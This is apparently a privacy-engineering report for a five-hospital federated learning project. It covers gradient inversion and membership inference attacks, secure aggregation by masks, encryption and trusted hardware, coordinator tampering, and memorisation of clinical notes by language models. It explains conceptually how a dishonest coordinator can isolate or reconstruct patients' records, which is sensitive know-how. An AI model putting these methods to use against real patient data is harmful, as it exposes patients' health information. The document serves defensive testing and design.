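Recovery did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising because the attack's equations assume that each participant sends a single gradient calculated at the shared starting weights. This result may hold only while local training barely changes the weights.

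The attack's success falls towards zero as the total amount of text grows, and it works fully on only one design of language model. The successful test above involved 2,048 tokens, while Hospital E's 300 radiology reports would come to 60,000, assuming 200 tokens each. A hospital that trains on a few dozen short notes per round is more exposed.

| Work | Records per step | Local steps | Model | Stage of training | Measure of success |
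|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Mostly 1; some tests with 2 or 16 | 1 | Image classifiers and object detectors | Mostly trained | Similarity score and inspection by eye |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | 64 to 1,024 | 1 | Two fully connected layers | Untrained | Exact record and label |
| Diana and colleagues | 2,048, or 128 to 512 with local training | 1, or 2 to 40 with local training | Three fully connected layers | Weights set by the coordinator | Exact record |
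| Kalikman and colleagues | 1 to 16 short texts | 1 | Gemma language models | Pretrained | Tokens in common |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | 32 short texts at each of four participants | 1, plus 20 other settings | Pythia and GPT-J language models | Pretrained | Exact sentence |

A record's influence on the gradient changes during training because it depends on how wrong the model is about that patient. Early on, the model is wrong about nearly everyone, so every patient's record has a noticeable effect. Later, patients the model already scores correctly add almost nothing to the gradient, while those it still gets wrong stand out.

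Most of these results are compatible, because the studies attacked different things. Valadi and colleagues attacked trained image models through an honest coordinator, whereas the successful attacks used untrained networks, tampered weights or text. The sceptics are probably right about a large, modern X-ray classifier trained over many steps. Their evidence does not cover small models, tables or notes from a care home, and they say it is an open question whether it transfers to other kinds of data. For the five hospitals, adding written reports to the project could raise the risk more than adding another thousand X-rays.

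### A test before real training

Published results can suggest which risks to look for, but they cannot show whether a particular project is safe, since changing the order of two operations inside a model was enough to reverse the outcome. The hospitals should therefore attack their own set-up. There are precedents in medical imaging, such as *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, which runs gradient inversion on MRI scans in a simulated federation.

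The group can run the test without the hospitals' patient data by giving 300 chest X-rays from a public collection to a stand-in for hospital E. The stand-in trains with the real software, the real starting model and the planned settings, then hands over its update. Someone who has not seen the images acts as the coordinator and receives everything a real coordinator would have, including the starting weights, the settings, the number of patients and any label shares or normalisation averages that the project sends. Withholding any of these would make the project look safer than it is.

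The attacker should start with the easiest case, which is one image and one training step on a model known to leak, such as the vulnerable version of ResNet-18. If the attack fails there, something is wrong with the attack. Valadi and colleagues found that one attack on an object detector worked only in double precision, which keeps more decimal places. In ordinary single precision it returned a blank image, which could have led a less careful team to record the model as safe.

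The group then changes one setting at a time until it reaches the real plan:

| Setting | Easiest for the attacker | Move towards |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 1 | 2, 8, 32, then the planned 100 |
| Local steps | 1 | 5, then the planned 15 |
| Stage of training | Untrained model | Models from the middle and end of a trial run |
| Normalisation averages | Frozen in training, and sent out | Calculated afresh in training, and kept at home |
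| Attacker's knowledge | An image generator trained on other X-rays | Smoothness only |

The last row shows how much of a result comes from the attacker's knowledge. The decision should still rest on the stronger attacker, because public X-ray collections are easy to find and a coordinator that builds medical software may already have one. If the project also uses text, *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) is a closer model for the test than work on encyclopaedia articles. It tests attacks on reports and discharge summaries at six simulated institutions, in batches of 64 to 256.

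Testing needs more than one attack because attacks exploit different things. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes some that use the statistics of natural images, others that use the model's design and others that use leaks from several rounds. The group should try division, subtraction of recovered records and at least two versions of the guessing method.

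Valadi and colleagues also offer a check that needs less than half as many calculations as a single attack. It follows a straight line from random noise to the true image and tests at each point whether the attack's measure of fit improves more in the direction of the true image than in random directions. If it does not, the attacker has nothing to guide the search. The check failed to tell vulnerable models from resistant ones on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so for an X-ray classifier at that resolution, the hospitals will have to run the attacks.

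### What to measure

Image similarity scores can be misleading. The usual score, SSIM (structural similarity), is 1 for identical images. Valadi and colleagues counted a reconstruction that scored 0.054 as a success because people could recognise its content, and one that scored 0.343 as a failure because only its colours were right. A mostly grey X-ray would probably score well against any other X-ray.

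A matching test is better. A radiologist sees a reconstruction next to ten real X-rays, one of which is the original, and picks the closest. Over 200 reconstructions, guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and would give 30 or more less than 2% of the time. To find out what the update adds, the group should repeat the test with images that the attacker made without seeing any update. If the radiologist matches those just as well, the attacker's general knowledge of chests explains the result.

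*Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a review of work on eye images, recommends treating image reconstruction and the inference of disease labels as separate threats. The attacker should therefore also guess each patient's diagnosis, and the group should compare those guesses with the best possible guesses from the published label shares. For tables and text, the natural measure is the number of records or sentences recovered exactly, along with the number of false ones the attacker believed were real. Averages can hide the patients most at risk, so the public images should include some of unusual patients, such as children and people with implants, and the group should report the worst cases separately. Finding out whether anybody could identify the patient from a recovered X-ray requires a separate test.

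Even if the attacker recovers none of 300 records, the true recovery rate could be as high as 1%, or three patients at hospital E. If the attacker also recovered nothing from ten stand-in hospitals with 300 different images each, that limit would fall to about 0.1%.

### Which result should stop the project

The hospitals should agree on the rules before anyone sees a result, because by then they will have spent months on contracts and software.

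| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A recognisable image, an exact record or a whole sentence comes back at the planned settings | Stop, change the plan and repeat the whole test |
| The attacker guesses individual diagnoses at the planned settings better than the label shares allow | Stop, because a diagnosis is health data even without the image |
| Recovery works only with tiny batches or one step | Continue, but make the software refuse those settings |
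| Recovery works only if the coordinator tampers | Continue only if every hospital checks the model before it trains |
| Nothing comes back even in the easiest case | Repair the attack before trusting any result |

One recovered record is enough reason to stop, because that patient is exposed even if the other 299 are safe. The project can then resume with a larger batch, a different model or a defence that hides or blurs updates, but only if it passes the test again. A passed test also goes out of date as attacks improve. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of a batch of 128, whereas the best earlier attack by an observer had recovered about 65 images on a network of the same width. The group should repeat the test when it changes the model or the settings, and when someone publishes a much stronger attack.

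### Why hospital E is the worst case

The test should use hospital E as its stand-in because nearly everything that protects patients depends on how many of them there are. Each patient counts for 1/300 of an average over E's records, compared with 1/12,000 at hospital A, and so has 40 times as much influence on the result. E also takes far fewer local steps per round than A, which blurs its update less. And a rare condition is more likely to belong to only one patient at E, whose record may then be the only one that activates a particular neuron.

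Hospital E's share of 1% gives it some protection against the other hospitals, which see only the combined update, but none against the coordinator. Over a hundred rounds, the coordinator also receives a hundred updates based on the same 300 people, and some attacks combine updates from several rounds. The test should therefore include an attacker who has kept every update from a full trial run.

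Small changes to E's training can help, but each has a drawback. Putting all 300 patients in one batch hides each of them in a larger group, but it reduces a pass through the data to a single step, the easiest case for attackers. More epochs add steps, but they let E's model drift further from the others. If E's stand-in fails and A's passes, the group could train without E. E would then lose its say in the project but could still use the finished model.

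## Hiding each hospital's update from the coordinator

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the coordinator learn that sum without seeing any individual update. A coordinator trying to reconstruct patient records would then have to work from a total covering 30,000 patients, instead of an update covering hospital E's 300.

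### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, which was designed at Google for phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the coordinator adds up the contributions.

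In the earlier example, hospital A changed a weight by +0.10 and has a 40% share, so it contributes 0.040. B contributes −0.015 and C contributes 0.040. Suppose A and B share a mask of 5, A and C share a mask of −2, and B and C share a mask of 7. The first hospital named in each pair adds the mask.

| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | Coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | +5, −2 | 3.040 |
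| B | −0.015 | −5, +7 | 1.985 |
| C | 0.040 | +2, −7 | −4.960 |
| Sum | 0.065 | 0 | **0.065** |

These masks are unsafe because they are whole numbers, so the decimals in 3.040 reveal A's contribution. Real software turns each contribution into a whole number and does the arithmetic on a fixed range that wraps around like a clock. If the range is 0 to 9,999 and A's contribution is 40, a mask of 9,975 gives 10,015, which wraps around to 15. A's mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so the 15 reveals nothing about A's contribution.

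Each pair of hospitals generates its masks from a shared secret, so they don't have to send each other millions of masks. Each hospital publishes a public key and keeps a private one. Any two can then calculate the same secret, each using its own private key and the other's public key. The coordinator passes the public keys along but cannot calculate the secret. Both hospitals feed the secret into a generator that produces a mask for every weight in the model.

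### When a hospital drops out

If C loses its connection before sending anything, A's and B's numbers add up to 5.025 instead of the true sum, 0.025. The extra 5 comes from the two masks that C's number would have cancelled. The coordinator could ask A and B for those masks, but one of them might drop out while answering.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can restore it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 4. C draws a straight line that starts at height 4 and has a random slope, say 3. It gives A the height at position 1, which is 7, and B the height at position 2, which is 10. A and B can together work out the line and its starting height, but either point alone is consistent with any starting height. A curve with more bends requires more pieces.

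Before each round, every hospital splits its private key into pieces and shares them among the others. If C drops out, A and B send their pieces to the coordinator, which rebuilds C's key, recalculates the two masks and removes them.

But if C was only slow, its −4.960 may arrive after the coordinator has rebuilt C's key, and the coordinator can then remove the masks and read 0.040. Each hospital therefore adds a second, private mask and gives the others pieces of it too. If C's private mask is 4, C sends −0.960, and removing the shared masks leaves 4.040, so the private mask still hides the 0.040. For each hospital, the others release pieces of its key if it dropped out or pieces of its private mask if it did not, but never both.

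A dishonest coordinator could tell A that C has dropped out and tell B that it hasn't, then collect both kinds of pieces. To prevent this, the 2017 protocol has the hospitals sign the list of who is still present and check one another's signatures before releasing anything. The protection also depends on how many pieces the coordinator needs. An earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), requires more than half the participants if the coordinator follows the procedure, two-thirds if it may lie about dropouts, and four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. With five hospitals, those thresholds are three, four and four.

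With a higher threshold, the system tolerates fewer dropouts. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the general rule that, for this kind of masking, the number of sites minus the dropouts must exceed the number of colluders. Five hospitals can withstand two dropouts and two colluders, or one dropout and three colluders.

### Encryption that allows addition

Homomorphic encryption lets the coordinator add numbers that it cannot read. In a simplified example, three hospitals share a secret key, 7, and write their contributions in thousandths as 40, −15 and 40. Each hospital multiplies a random number by 7 and adds the result to its contribution.

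| Hospital | Contribution | Random number | Encrypted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 13 | 131 |
| B | −15 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 22 | 194 |
| Sum | 65 | 40 | 345 |

The coordinator receives the last two columns and adds up each one. A hospital with the key then calculates 345 − 40 × 7 = 65. The coordinator does not learn even the sum unless a hospital shares it, which is an advantage over masks.

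Anyone who knew A's contribution could work out this key, because (131 − 40) / 13 = 7. Real schemes prevent this with much longer keys and a small random error in each encrypted number. But someone who sees a decrypted result and knows the exact answer can calculate the error, and can recover the key from enough of these errors. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) explains that the standard remedy is to add a lot of extra noise during decryption, which can double the data sent. It proposes a protocol that avoids most of this increase.

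The greater weakness is the shared key. If one hospital gives it to the coordinator, the coordinator can read every hospital's updates, including any it has stored from earlier rounds. Splitting the key so that the hospitals must decrypt together removes this weakness. The protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues protects an honest hospital even if the coordinator and all the other hospitals pool what they know, though the other hospitals can always subtract their own contributions from the result. The protocol assumes that everyone follows the procedure, and it needs every hospital to help with decryption.

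*Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a system that needs only *k* hospitals to respond and is secure against up to *k* − 1 dishonest parties, including the coordinator. With *k* = 3, two of the five hospitals could be offline, but the coordinator and two hospitals together could break the protection.

Health records stay sensitive for decades, so an attacker could store the protected updates now and decrypt them later. The encryption schemes above rely on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called Ring-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack by Anthropic on some versions of this problem. The attack is far from practical, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, but CIRG expects the attack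 to get better. It recommends designing systems so that their encryption schemes are easy to replace. Masks are no safer against this threat, because the Google protocol uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which a large quantum computer would break sooner than Ring-LWE. The hospitals can replace Diffie–Hellman with a post-quantum method.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's administrator cannot read it. The hospitals send encrypted updates, which the processor decrypts and combines inside that area. Before sending anything, each hospital checks a signed statement from the chip that identifies the code it is running. Goldstein and colleagues note that secure payment systems already use such hardware.

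A trusted execution environment should need much less computation than homomorphic encryption because it works on decrypted updates. Its code can also inspect individual updates for poisoning, which is difficult with the other methods. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the chips that provide these environments, and a successful attack would reveal every hospital's update.

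| Method | What the hospitals must trust | Main cost | If that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Too few hospitals will help the coordinator to reach the threshold | Several exchanges per round | Coordinator can unmask individual updates |
| Encryption, one shared key | No hospital will give the coordinator the key | Larger updates | Coordinator can read all updates, including stored ones |
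| Encryption, split key | Too few parties will collude to decrypt | Larger updates and joint decryption | Colluders can read individual updates |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker and the code inside | Special processors and checks on the code | Whoever breaks in can read all updates |

### What it costs in medical systems

Rajabi and Toorani (2026) tested masks while training a model with about 60,000 weights on recordings of brain activity, in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*. With ten simulated hospitals, 100 rounds took 1 hour 45 minutes without protection and 2 hours 44 minutes with masks. Aggregation accounted for only about nine seconds of the difference, so most of the delay probably came from the software and the extra exchanges. Protection against a lying coordinator added less than half a minute. The tests included no dropouts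 or actual tampering, so they don't show how long recovery takes.

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, predicted heart disease from the records of four Swedish counties, running the software on separate machines. Their neural network had only 66 weights. Training took 10 hours 29 minutes without protection and 17 hours 42 minutes with homomorphic encryption, although encrypting and decrypting an update together took about 0.02 seconds. A version that added noise instead of encrypting took almost as long, so encryption itself can hardly explain the seven extra hours. Encryption did not lower the AUC, which was 0.686 with it and 0.680 without.

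In the same project, one server held the coordinator and two of the four counties' datasets. The counties needed the private key to decrypt results, so an administrator of that server might have had access to both the encrypted updates and the key. This was a technical trial, but a hospital consortium could easily make the same mistake by letting one member host the coordinator.

*MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) used homomorphic encryption with a split key. The encryption added seven or eight seconds to a round for both a small model and a larger one.

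| System | Protection | Time without | Time with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabi and Toorani, 100 rounds | Masks | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 44 min | 56% |
| Sharma and colleagues, 250 rounds | Encryption | 10 h 29 min | 17 h 42 min | 69% |
| *MOSAIC-FL*, small model, one round | Encryption, split key | 10.6 s | 17.3 s | 64% |
| *MOSAIC-FL*, larger model, one round | Encryption, split key | 159.2 s | 167.1 s | 5% |

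The percentages depend heavily on how long training takes. In the UK–Thailand test, a round lasted about 12 minutes, so eight more seconds would have added about 1%.

The method also affects how much data each hospital sends. Masking adds a little, because each masked number needs enough bits to hold the sum across all hospitals. By the formula in the 2016 paper, five hospitals that each send ten million 16-bit weights would transfer about 24 megabytes each per round instead of 20. Homomorphic encryption can increase the data by a much larger factor when the model is small. The Swedish network's 66 weights became 5.4 megabytes. The ratio should be far better for a large model, because one encrypted block can hold thousands of numbers.

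Some projects reduce the overhead of encryption by encrypting less data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) encrypts 768 numbers that summarise each tissue image, instead of whole model updates, which adds 6.5% to training time. These summaries describe individual images, so if the key leaked, they could expose more about one patient than an averaged update would.

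### Subtracting what is already known

Secure aggregation does not stop hospitals A to D from working out E's result by subtraction, as in the earlier example. They need only their own numbers and the published total, so better cryptography would not help. If only A, B and C cooperate, they learn just the combined contribution of D and E, −0.008.

The defences are to recruit more hospitals, require a minimum number of them in each round, and forbid such calculations in the agreement. Adding noise also helps, because it obscures whatever remains after the subtraction.

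The coordinator may also be able to work out one hospital's change by comparing rounds. The five hospitals' contributions total 0.057. If E misses the next round and the others return the same results, the total is 0.047. Dividing the difference of 0.010 by E's share of 0.01 gives E's change of +1.00.

The other hospitals' updates normally change between rounds, which makes it harder for the coordinator to isolate one hospital's update by comparing the totals. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) warns that the other updates may change very little near the end of training, or if the coordinator sends out the same model twice. The usual guarantee of secure aggregation covers each round separately and does not prevent such comparisons.

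The remedy is to control who takes part in each round. D and E could always join or miss a round together, so that comparing rounds reveals only their combined contribution. That hides E quite well, because D has nine times as many patients. With only five hospitals, it may be simpler to repeat any round that a hospital misses. Each hospital should also refuse to train twice on the same starting model.

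### What the total still reveals

A total over many patients can still reveal one patient's record. If only one patient in the federation, at hospital E, activates a particular neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the record from the total, just as it would from E's own update. Multiplying E's update by its 1% share does not prevent this, because it shrinks all the gradients equally and leaves their ratios unchanged.

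Secure aggregation does make it harder to tell where the record came from. In the 2016 paper's example of phone keyboards, the coordinator learns that at least one person typed a certain word, but not who. This protects hospital patients less, because a recovered X-ray may identify the patient even if the hospital is unknown. Rajabi and Toorani also caution that a total may reveal patterns from one site when there are few sites or their data differ greatly.

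The hospitals should therefore run the earlier leak test on the total as well as on hospital E's update. Homomorphic encryption can hide the total from the coordinator, but the other hospitals still see it. Adding noise is the main protection against the remaining leakage.

### A coordinator that tampers

A coordinator that departs from the procedure can try to make the total equal one hospital's update. It could send hospitals A to D a model whose neurons are all switched off, so that their updates are zero, and send E the normal model. The masks would still cancel, and the total would be E's update alone. Rajabi and Toorani cite work from 2022 that demonstrated this kind of attack.

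Comparing checksums before training would reveal whether the hospitals had received different models. The hospitals can also include the checksum in the calculation of the masks, so that the masks cancel only if everyone received the same model. They still need to test the weights in case all five received the same tampered model.

The coordinator could also invent participants. If it controlled three of the five "hospitals" in a round, it could subtract their contributions from the total and learn much more about the remaining two. The 2017 protocol prevents this by having participants register their signing keys with a trusted third party in advance. Five hospitals that already have a contract can exchange keys directly instead.

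The coordinator could also return a false total. Rajabi and Toorani add a "notary", which must be independent of the coordinator. It receives a few check numbers from each hospital and lets the hospitals verify the total. With ten sites, this roughly doubled the data exchanged. The check does not detect when the coordinator leaves a hospital out of both the list of participants and the total.

### Poisoned updates

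Hiding each hospital's update also prevents the coordinator from spotting a bad one. If hospital E returned 102 instead of 2.00, the coordinator would see only that the total had risen by 1.00 and could not tell which hospital was responsible. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that this lets an attacker submit any erroneous values.

One response is to have each hospital prove that its update is within agreed limits without revealing the update. Rajabi and Toorani describe ACORN, a system that does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the recipient that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Such a proof would stop the 102, but not an attacker who stays within the limits.

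*SAFELearning* instead lets the coordinator compare subtotals from random groups of participants. This suits large federations better than small ones, because a subtotal from two hospitals does little to hide either one's update. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether robust methods such as the median work with existing secure aggregation, which mostly calculates sums.

The five hospitals can still monitor the shared model's scores without seeing each other's updates. Before using real records, they can also run a trial without masks on public images. This should reveal software faults and data formatting errors, but not wrong labels in a hospital's own records.

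### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on how many sites there are and how much they trust the coordinator. The boundaries in this table are rules of thumb.

| Sites | Coordinator follows the procedure but may look | Coordinator may tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Encryption with a key that only the two sites hold | The same, plus checks on the model |
| 3 to about 20 | Masks between all pairs, or split-key encryption to hide the total too | Masks with signed lists, a threshold of at least two-thirds, and checks on the model |
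| More than about 20 | Masks between each site and a few others | The same, with signed lists and checks on the model |

With two sites, no method hides either site's update from the other, because each can subtract its own from the total. With many sites, sharing masks between every pair slows aggregation, since five hospitals form 10 pairs and seventy form 2,415. In Rajabi and Toorani's tests with seventy sites, aggregation over 100 rounds took 814 seconds with the original Google protocol and 49 seconds when each site shared masks with only 11 others. With ten sites, the difference was less than three seconds.

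Encryption with a single key shared by the hospitals is suitable only if the coordinator is independent of all of them. If hospital A runs the coordinator, A has both the key and everyone's encrypted updates, so it can decrypt every update.

For the five hospitals, masks between all pairs with a threshold of four seem the best choice. They add little overhead at this size, and the round can finish if one hospital drops out, though the others should repeat it if the missing one is E. Trusted hardware would be better if the hospitals expect frequent data errors and want the software to inspect each update. If they trust the coordinator completely, they could skip secure aggregation and inspect updates themselves, but a break-in at the coordinator could expose all five hospitals' updates.

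## Testing what the finished model reveals about patients

Secure aggregation hides the hospitals' updates during training, but the hospitals still want other people to use the finished model. Anyone who can send it a patient's X-ray and read the answer can try to work out whether that patient's records were in the training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on seven medical datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They point out that federated learning provides "no protection" against it, because the attack targets a fully trained model.

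The finished federated model has learned from the same patients as a model trained on pooled data would. With size-weighted averaging, each patient also has the same weight as in a pooled dataset. Hospital A's 12,000 patients share 40% of the weight and hospital E's 300 patients share 1%, which is 1/30,000 per patient at both hospitals.

### How membership inference works

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. In a simple attack, the attacker uses one cut-off for everybody, guessing that a patient was in the training data if the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability above, say, 95%. This works badly because any decent model is confident about an obvious pneumonia, even if the patient wasn't in the training data.

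*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, which sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the patient's X-ray and some without. Each reference model gives a probability *p* for the correct diagnosis. The attacker converts it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve, and checks which group the hospitals' model resembles.

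In an invented example, a patient has an unusual pneumonia. Reference models trained without the patient's X-ray have an average converted score of 1 (a probability of 73%), and those trained with it average 3 (95%), both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 from the hospitals' model is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't. For an X-ray that is easy to classify, both groups might average 5, and then a confident answer wouldn't help the attacker determine whether the X-ray was used in training.

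The original method can require more than a hundred reference models, but a newer version needs only one or two. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single existing model as the reference, which takes no special hardware. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores are not comparable with those from a standard test because the members and non-members came from different hospitals.

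### What a positive result means

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, identifies 50 members with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The attacker is right about 1,025 times out of 2,000, or 51%. Another attack might reach 51% through a tiny advantage on everyone, without being sure about anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members.

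How much a membership attack reveals about a person depends partly on how likely that person was to be in the training data before the attack. Suppose hospitals trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, and the attacker thinks a person has a 1% chance of being one of them. Among 100,000 such people, 1,000 are members. A test that catches 5% of members with a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 50 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a person it flags has about a 34% chance (50/149) of being a member. A test that catches 60% of members with a 40% false alarm rate would raise the chance from 1% to only 1.5%.

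*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an inference has to be unequivocal to be a real privacy threat, and that this is very rare. It questions whether the risk justifies defences that make models less useful. The example partly supports this view, because two out of three flagged people are not members. But an employer who knows that somebody was treated at the right hospital in the right year might start with a 50% chance that the person is a member, and a positive result on the same test would raise that to 98%. People flagged by mistake could also suffer if somebody acts on the result.

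The harm from revealing that someone's record was in the training data depends on whose records the data contains. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so an attacker who finds out that a person was included learns their diagnosis without recovering any part of their record.

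The five hospitals' classifier trains on both healthy and sick patients, so membership in the training data reveals only that a person had a chest X-ray at one of the five. That can still matter. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) note in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that membership can reveal where a person received care. If the hospitals later built a version using only patients from a lung cancer clinic, the same attack would reveal that a person had been a patient at that clinic.

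### Evidence from medical images

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's records and about 100 had not. For each record, they calculated an attack AUC, which is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. They gave each patient the highest score among their records, since one exposed record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

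Average attack success was close to guessing on every dataset, but each dataset had a few highly vulnerable patients. Larger models put more patients at risk. On a collection of skin images, the share of patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more rose from zero with the smallest model to about one in ten with the largest model tested. The largest model was also much better at diagnosis, so the hospitals would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

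Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested a set-up close to the UK–Thailand trial's, keeping a large existing model fixed and training only a small final part. The table shows some of their results on CheXpert, a public collection of American chest X-rays. The last column applies the calculation above, with a starting chance of 1%.

| Fixed model and trained part | Diagnostic AUC | Members caught at 0.1% false alarms | Patients with attack AUC of 0.9 or more | Chance of membership after a positive result |
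|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, one layer | 0.733 | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |
| DINOv2, small network | 0.715 | 5.3% | 28.3% | 35% |
| RAD-DINO, one layer | 0.772 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 23% |
| RAD-DINO, small network | 0.766 | 12.4% | 59.6% | 56% |

The last two rows diagnose about equally well, but the small network exposes far more patients. When Askari and Golnari trained the RAD-DINO network for 5 epochs instead of 30, the overall attack AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694 and the diagnostic AUC did not change. RAD-DINO had already seen CheXpert images before these tests, so its figures are probably too high.

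### Evidence from records and genomes

Results for tables of health records depend heavily on the type of model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, measured memorisation as a change in a model's prediction for a record caused by including that patient in training. On emergency department records, they found it for 93.5% of training records with a random forest, 3.6% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression. The random forest was much worse than the neural network here, although a hospital might assume it is safer because it is an older method.

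Tonekaboni and colleagues found less cause for concern in EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes. A membership attack using up to 1,024 codes and other entries from a patient's history found no statistically significant difference between patients whose records were in the training data and those whose records were not. Knowing only a patient's age did not help an attacker predict a sensitive diagnosis. Predictions improved when the attacker supplied 50 codes from the record, but much of that improvement may come from ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose laboratory results pointed to it.

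Genomic data are risky because they contain so many measurements per person. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST ran a contest in which teams attacked a federated model trained on 125,767 gene variants from soybean plants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack in which the coordinator cooperates with one of the four participants. The attack was 90.8% accurate on that participant's data, where the correct answers were known. That test covered only about a hundred records, most of them probably not used in training, so the figure may overstate the attack's success. The attacker could also query each participant's own model, which secure aggregation would prevent. Still, no participant had many more records than hospital E, and models trained on so few records with so many variables tend to memorise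 them.

### Language models that repeat clinical notes

A language model can reproduce parts of a patient's record, as well as confirm that the patient was in its training data. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a general language model on 378,000 notes from 192 American family practices. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of starting information.

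Given public facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model guessed sensitive diagnoses at close to chance. Given a name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location, it produced outputs containing text copied from the patient's training notes 95.9% of the time. An appointment reminder could supply those details. The outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so one reminder could reveal text from several years of care.

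The researchers also measured how well the outputs revealed six sensitive diagnoses. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, counting only outputs that mentioned the condition. Because a model can guess some diagnoses from age and sex alone, they compared these scores with those for matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, which were 0.29 and 0.32 lower.

Copied text is not always a leak, since 36% of the matching text was standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain", which reveals little about anyone. The study may also overstate the risk, because the notes included patients' names and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The hospitals would normally remove names before training, but a note can still identify somebody through their job, town and family circumstances.

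### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect a patient's care, because hospitals are likely to use the classifier on the same people whose records trained it. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues compared predictions for returning patients from models trained with and without their earlier records. Models trained on a patient's earlier healthy record were more likely to miss a new disease. Most differences in the predictions were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared more than 25 years after the last training record.

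The same effect made the model look better than it was for a patient whose condition had not changed. If the hospitals split their data by patient, they cannot detect either problem from their test scores, because no test patient has appeared in training.

Federated learning has a practical advantage over pooling anonymised records, which usually leaves the clinic using the model unable to tell who was in the training data. Hospital A can keep a list of its own training patients and warn its doctors when one returns, provided that the law allows it to keep the list for this purpose. It could also send those patients' X-rays to a second model trained without their data.

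### Who is most exposed

Patients who differ from the rest are at greater risk, because the model has few similar examples to learn from. In the breast X-ray data that Knolle and colleagues audited, images with signs of possible cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records.

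Small groups were generally over-represented, but group size explained only part of the difference. Askari and Golnari found that a patient's risk did not depend on how strongly the model's image features encoded age, sex or race. The attack was just as successful after most of the easily readable information about these traits was removed. Unusual findings and X-rays unlike anyone else's predicted risk better, but still left most of the variation between patients unexplained. Hospitals therefore cannot protect the right people by listing vulnerable groups in advance.

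Rare diseases combine several of these problems because the patients are unusual, the training group is small, and membership may reveal the diagnosis. A model may also need to learn from atypical records individually to do well on similar patients later, so leaving these patients out of training would protect them from the attack but could give them a worse classifier.

Hospital E's patients have no extra weight in the finished model under ordinary averaging. If the group instead counts every hospital equally to help small sites, each of E's patients would have 40 times as much influence as each of A's. A final layer trained only at hospital E would expose E's patients even more, so the hospital should audit that layer separately and avoid sharing it.

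### What insiders can add

Federated training creates one risk that central training does not, because it gives several parties copies of the unfinished model. After 100 rounds, hospital D holds 100 versions of the shared model, even with secure aggregation. Without secure aggregation, the coordinator also holds 100 versions of each hospital's own model.

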